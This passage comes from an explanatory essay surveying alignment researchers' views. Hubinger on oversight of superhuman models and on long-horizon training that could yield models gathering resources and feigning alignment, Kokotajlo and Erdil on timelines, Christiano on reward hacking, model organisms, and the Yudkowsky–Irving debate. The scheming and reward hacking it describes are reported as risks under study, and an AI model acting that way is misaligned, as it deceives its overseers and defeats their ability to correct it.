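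Hubinger worries that systems smarter than the people overseeing them may have faults too subtle for anyone to see. He thinks developers have barely met this problem, because people can still understand what models do by reading the record, even if long records take a lot of work. Success so far is therefore weak evidence about what comes next. Jan Leike, his colleague at Anthropic, made a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Models have since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but Lean can check those proofs, so they don't test whether people can oversee work that has no such checker.

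Hubinger was also concerned about training that rewards a model for pursuing goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business. Such training could favour models that gather resources and influence, and that pretend to be aligned in order to protect their goals. In early 2024, he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%. In November 2025, he still found it the most concerning possibility, and noted that developers had not yet done much training of that kind. The good behaviour of models up to then was therefore little evidence about this risk.

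Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed on a similar point in a November 2026 discussion, which Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They differed over how well future AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and how relevant it is that current systems mostly seem nice.

Kokotajlo and Erdil also differed over how much time there is to learn. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. OpenAI's case for learning from each system assumes that the next one will not be too different and that there is time to apply the lessons. If several generations of models arrived within months, a fault that takes a year to surface would be discovered only after people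 had stopped using the model, and its successors might already have inherited it.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models (interview summarized in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and that the remaining hope is for AI systems to find a solution during the intelligence explosion. AI would then be doing the kind of research that Bowkis and colleagues think people will struggle to check.

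If developers can't learn from the decisive test, they have to prepare for it some other way. Hubinger suggests practising on "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately misaligned in a particular way. As with planted flaws, the researchers know what is wrong, so they can measure whether a training method detects or removes it, but the exercise is useful only if the model organism resembles real misalignment. He also suggests examining what happens inside a model, because a more capable model may get better at acting well in tests without getting better at hiding its thoughts. The eventual aim is a training process that people can trust to work the first time, even when they can't fully evaluate the result.

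Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving disagree about whether people can succeed at this. In their August 2026 debate, which gustaf (2026) published in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. He also co-wrote Bowkis and colleagues' paper, so his disagreement does not come from confidence that deployment will correct the errors.
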